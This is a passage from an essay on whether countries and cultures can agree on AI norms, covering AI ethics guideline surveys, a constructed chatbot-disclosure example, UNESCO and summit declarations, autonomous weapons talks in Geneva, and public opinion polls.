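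Stix and Maas would remedy this by tying every agreement to a concrete, actionable policy. This helps with vagueness but can make agreements more brittle, since a list of safety tests may go out of date long before a general commitment to safety does. They suggest choosing policies that don't depend on further advances in AI and won't become obsolete if those advances happen. Some policies meet this standard, but it excludes some of the most useful ones, such as tests for dangers that only newer models pose.

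### Cultures as joint authors

In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025), Ammar Younas, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that much of the literature, including the work of ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, treats cultures as perspectives to manage within a larger ethical scheme. Younas thinks cultures should instead write the ethics of AI together. On this view, people from different traditions don't need to share values before they meet, because they can form shared values through discussion and disagreement.

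Younas discusses the fear that AI will become a powerful and hostile new species, among other examples. Islamic accounts of the end of the world also describe figures of immense power, but place them within a divine plan that tests human responsibility. In many Indigenous American and African traditions, people and powerful nonhuman beings have obligations to each other. Younas accepts that AI poses real risks, but thinks these traditions could help people consider what living with powerful machines would require.

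The other illustration is Linking AI Principles, a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and research institutions around the world. Younas finds common themes in it, including fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, and takes this as evidence that cultures are already creating ethics together. This evidence is weak because, as Younas notes, "fairness" may mean equal rights in one tradition, social harmony in another and divine justice in a third, so the documents may share little more than the word. Many of them also refer to each other, and an institution can copy a list of principles without any discussion between cultures.

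The proposal itself is more persuasive, and it avoids a choice between shared foundations and none. Younas wants people from different traditions to help choose the vocabulary and priorities of AI ethics from the beginning, whereas they are often consulted only after someone else has written a draft. In the meantime, they could adopt a narrow rule and use their experience with it to look for common reasons, though it is hard to predict how much they would find.

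### A constructed example: chatbot disclosure

Suppose that three parties agree on a rule that chatbots must disclose at the start of every conversation that they are machines. The rule is specific, so the parties have avoided the vagueness that worries Stix and Maas. But each has its own reason:

- **Party A** wants to protect personal autonomy. People should be able to decide for themselves whether to deal with a machine.
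- **Party B** wants to prevent fraud by people who use chatbots to impersonate humans.
- **Party C** wants the state to be able to trace what machines write and say.

Four new cases then come up. In the first, a chatbot phones people and tries to get their bank details. In the second, an adult who uses a companion app knows the companion is a machine and has waived the reminders. In the third, a government runs a chatbot that poses as an ordinary citizen. In the fourth, a person signs and sends a text an AI model wrote.

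| New case | A: autonomy | B: fraud prevention | C: traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam call | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Companion app with reminders waived | Not required | Not required | Disclose |
| Government-run persona | Disclose | Not required | Not required |
| AI text signed by a person | Not required | Not required | Disclose |

The three parties' reasons lead to the same conclusion in only one of the four cases. The companion app's user has made an informed choice and nobody has cheated them, so only Party C still wants disclosure. Citizens who talk to the government's persona don't know what they are dealing with, which matters to Party A, but Party B sees no fraud and Party C already knows which messages its own systems produce. When a person signs an AI-written text, Parties A and B are satisfied because someone has taken responsibility for it, but Party C wants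 a record of the machine's part. Someone could dispute these answers. For example, Party B might decide that official impersonation makes people easier to defraud.

The rule's wording doesn't settle the matter either. Read literally, it requires disclosure in the first three cases and doesn't cover the fourth. None of the three reasons leads to exactly that result, so each party has a motive to ask for an exception or an extension. Adopting autonomy as the shared reason would have given them more guidance, but B and C might not have signed. The parties could also have disagreed later about whether autonomy includes the right to waive a reminder.

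A review clause would let the parties deal with such cases. They could agree to meet every two years and keep the existing rule unless all of them accept a change. At the first meeting, they might let adults waive the reminders as long as the app adds a hidden mark that identifies its output as machine-made. This would respect the user's choice and still give C the traceability it wants. The same kind of mark could cover AI text that a person signs. The government persona is harder, because only A's reason calls for disclosure and another party may want to run such personas itself. A might have to offer something in exchange. Reviews also give a dissatisfied party a regular opportunity to threaten to leave.

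The parties could also reason by analogy from the scam call, on which they already agree. A might argue that the government persona is similar because in both cases someone hides a machine to influence people who would otherwise be more careful. B could accept this without adopting a theory of autonomy. The companion app is different because its user isn't deceived. But C could argue that it still resembles the scam call, because both produce machine speech that the state can't trace. This is Dworkin's problem again, and the parties have no judge to decide which similarity matters. They could ask a standing committee to publish a reasoned opinion on each new case. Even if its opinions weren't binding, a party that rejected one would have to explain why.

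The parties could also draw up a table like this one before signing, so that they would know where their agreement was likely to break down. This would answer part of Stix and Maas's worry about brittleness, but it might also lead one of the parties not to sign.

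## What international agreements on AI show

Whether countries share reasons for AI norms hardly matters if they can't agree on the norms. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think that countries can often agree on practices while disagreeing about abstract values, and that cultural differences are less of an obstacle than people claim. Since 2019, governments have adopted, weakened and refused enough texts on AI that we can test both claims.

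### Counting principles

In an influential early survey, *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena coded the ethical principles in 84 sets of guidelines from governments, companies and other organizations. They found the documents by searching for keywords and following links from one document to the next. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68, and privacy in 47, but no principle appeared in all 84. African and South American countries were represented in the guidelines only through international organizations.

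Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 documents in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023). Transparency was again the most common principle, appearing in 82.5% of documents, while fairness appeared in 75.5% and privacy in 68.5%. Privacy had appeared in 56% of the earlier sample, but the two teams used different samples and categories, so the rise doesn't show that countries were converging.

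Both counts mainly measure vocabulary. Jobin and her coauthors found that "transparency" covered several things, from explaining an automated decision to disclosing what data a system uses. And if a company and a government both list fairness among their values, that doesn't mean they have agreed to anything with each other.

The Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2019, call for AI that respects "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights", reduces discrimination and benefits all humankind. Most of this language would also fit in a European government's AI principles. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues point out that countries may rank the same principles differently, for example when privacy conflicts with security, and that "autonomy" has different associations in different philosophical traditions.

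*The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Miranda Gabbott's 2023 essay on their paper, contrasts the Beijing principles with China's use of AI to surveil minorities. The surveillance could reflect a different understanding of privacy or simple disregard for it. The principles are too general to show which, and the research institute that issued them has no authority over the police.

A word count can also miss agreement. Sarah Bosscha, who compares European and Chinese AI legislation, told Gabbott that the biggest difference is that Europe has no parallel to the Confucian value of "harmony". This value is often understood as a person's obligation to help their community flourish. Yet a 2019 EU document on AI emphasizes community relations without using the word "harmony".

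### From principles to rules

These documents show which ideas are popular, but governments have also adopted texts jointly. For each joint text, we can ask which of Sunstein's three kinds of agreement it is and whether an outsider could tell if a signatory broke it.

All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, when the United States was not a member. Much of the agreement is on abstractions such as human dignity, which each government applies for itself. But the Recommendation also rules out using AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance", which is closer to a mid-level principle. China accepted this despite its social credit system, which suggests that the wording is open to very different interpretations. A government can describe its scores as credit ratings and its cameras as ordinary policing. The Recommendation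 isn't binding, so even a clear breach would bring criticism at most.

The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi is an agreement on an abstraction. Dozens of countries endorsed it, including the United States and China. It calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and relies on voluntary initiatives, so it is hard to think of anything a government could do that would clearly break it.

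The most specific of these texts, and one of the shortest, is the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It comes close to an agreement on particulars because it concerns a single decision. The two governments could accept it on the grounds that a software error shouldn't start a nuclear war, without sharing a theory of human dignity or just war.

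A breach would be obvious if a machine launched missiles without a human order. Lesser breaches would be harder to establish, because outsiders can't inspect nuclear command systems and control is a matter of degree. A president with a few minutes to approve a strike recommended by software is still formally in control. The promise also required little of either government, since neither had announced any plan to hand the decision to a machine. Still, two rivals with very different political systems reached a fairly concrete agreement.

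### The autonomous weapons talks

States have found it much harder to agree on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the experts work on the content without first deciding whether the instrument would be binding. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, more than 70 had said so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

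That month the parties agreed on a text defining the weapons, though campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Human Rights Watch still thought the text was a sufficient foundation for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to begin. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations, and halfway through the week campaigners counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, the figure in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favors a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*,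 describes how the proposal changed:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon, the plan was for a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, adding new rules only "where appropriate".
3. Around two on Saturday morning, the draft committed states to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer settled whether it would be binding.
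4. By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Conference president Julien Thoni confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he told AFP that the next two years should clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate.

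In Sunstein's account, judges who disagree about an abstraction look for something more particular that they can all accept. The delegates in Geneva instead removed particulars until nobody objected, which left an agreement on procedure. Anyone will be able to check in 2028 whether the parties produced an instrument, but no state has yet accepted a new limit on any weapon.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

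Britain will try a different forum when it takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
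- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The last of these is an abstraction. The guardrails on incident reports and independent checks are mid-level principles that could become specific rules. The same announcement describes a British bill that would require reports of serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, a deadline that is easy to check. The proposal sets no such deadline for AI incidents, only a request that developers be "quick". Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, plans to publish more detailed standards for discussion.

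A breach of human control may be the hardest of the four to detect, even though human control sounds the most concrete. The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that the Institute thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A developer could therefore break its promise without knowing it. Chatham House argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain also needs the United States and China to take part.

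### Is cultural difference what stops agreement?

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, India, Japan and France, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments.

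Cultural distance does not seem to be the main obstacle to agreement, since France did not find it easier to agree with Britain than with China. Positions on autonomous weapons don't follow cultural lines either. In September 2026, Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations, and Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leading supporters, Geo News reported. India had hosted the New Delhi summit seven months earlier, which shows that a government can welcome trustworthy AI in general while resisting talks about a binding limit.

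A 2018 analysis that ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite listed the United States, Russia, Britain, Israel and France as opponents of a ban on fully autonomous weapons. These countries have little in common in religion or political philosophy, but they all have advanced militaries. The New Indian Express likewise says the United States and Russia are reluctant because they have the technology. China supported banning the use of these weapons on the battlefield, but not their development or production. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration on its responsible use. The United States and China both declined.

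All this supports a rival explanation, that interest and power matter more than values. States accept a norm when they give up little by doing so or when it protects them from something they fear, and the most powerful states can refuse a norm that would constrain them. This also explains why the United States and China agreed about nuclear weapons. Both would lose from an accidental nuclear war, and neither had to give up an advantage to agree.

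However, a country's interests depend partly on what its government values. The United States signed a declaration on AI safety alongside China at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but refused to sign the Paris statement fifteen months later. Although the two texts differed, America's strategic position had changed less than its government had, and the new administration was much more hostile to regulation. This was a disagreement about values within American politics rather than between civilizations.

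Cultural differences might also matter more once states negotiate the content of a rule. The Geneva talks stalled over whether to negotiate at all, so they provide little evidence about whether different traditions would disagree about, say, human dignity in war.

Misunderstandings can also serve people's interests, which makes them harder to correct. Western commentators widely read a 2017 Chinese plan as a bid for technological domination, partly because of a translation in which China would become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The former diplomat Fu Ying says the aim was to become one such center among others. Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google's parent company, cited the plan as evidence that China would dominate AI. Gabbott notes that Schmidt led a US commission on AI and national security while his venture capital firm invested in companies that won federal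 contracts. ÓhÉigeartaigh told her that if there is a race, it is between American technology companies, and that he worries they use China to justify moving too fast.

### Can experts and protesters move powerful actors?

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues anticipate the objection that powerful states and companies have little reason to cooperate. They reply that international networks of experts, or "epistemic communities", have influenced such actors before. They cite Cold War arms control and the scientists who helped countries coordinate their policies to protect the ozone layer.

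Their main example from AI is Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze footage. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's involvement, and some resigned. Google then announced it wouldn't renew its Maven contract or bid on a $10 billion cloud computing contract with the Defense Department.

The protest changed Google's behavior for several years, but it did not stop the military from using the technology. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work on Maven, and NATO bought a version of the system in 2025. In February of that year, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

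Campaigners and experts have had more lasting influence on autonomous weapons. They played a leading role in bringing the issue to the UN, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that 28 countries supported a ban in 2018. In 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that wanted a binding instrument. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because such an instrument could regulate some weapons without banning them, but support for legal limits still seems to have grown considerably. However, campaigners and experts did not win over the states whose consent mattered most, and under a consensus rule any one of them can block a treaty.

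The ozone precedent may be too encouraging, because every country stood to lose from a thinner ozone layer and manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals that damaged it. A government that gives up autonomous weapons, by contrast, has to worry that its rivals will keep theirs. Experts probably help most when states have a common interest they haven't fully recognized, as they may with nuclear command systems.

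Experts have also had some success within Europe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expected experts' work to shape binding regulation, citing a group of 52 specialists who strongly influenced a European Commission white paper in 2020. The EU adopted its AI Act four years later. Like the UNESCO Recommendation, the Act addresses social scoring, but it specifies which practices are illegal and provides for fines. The EU could do this because its members already shared a legislature and a court.

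Contact between experts may also be useful when governments are not ready to agree. ÓhÉigeartaigh told Gabbott that American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences throughout the Cold War. According to a 2022 Stanford report that Gabbott cites, American and Chinese researchers still wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, although the number had fallen as political tension grew.

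### What do members of the public agree on?

A government's position may be poor evidence of what people in its country think. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Seventy percent thought AI regulation was necessary, and 87% wanted stronger laws against AI-generated misinformation.

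The figure on misinformation is more relevant because it concerns a particular problem. But people who want such laws may still disagree about what counts as misinformation and who should decide. The percentages also don't show why people wanted the laws.

Deliberative polls, in which people answer questions before and after discussing an issue in small groups, can get closer to specific rules. In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held one on how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users are informed, which is close to the disclosure rule in the constructed example. The four countries cover only a small part of the world's cultural range, and none is in Asia or Africa. Like the survey's figures, the poll's results don't show why people held their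 views.
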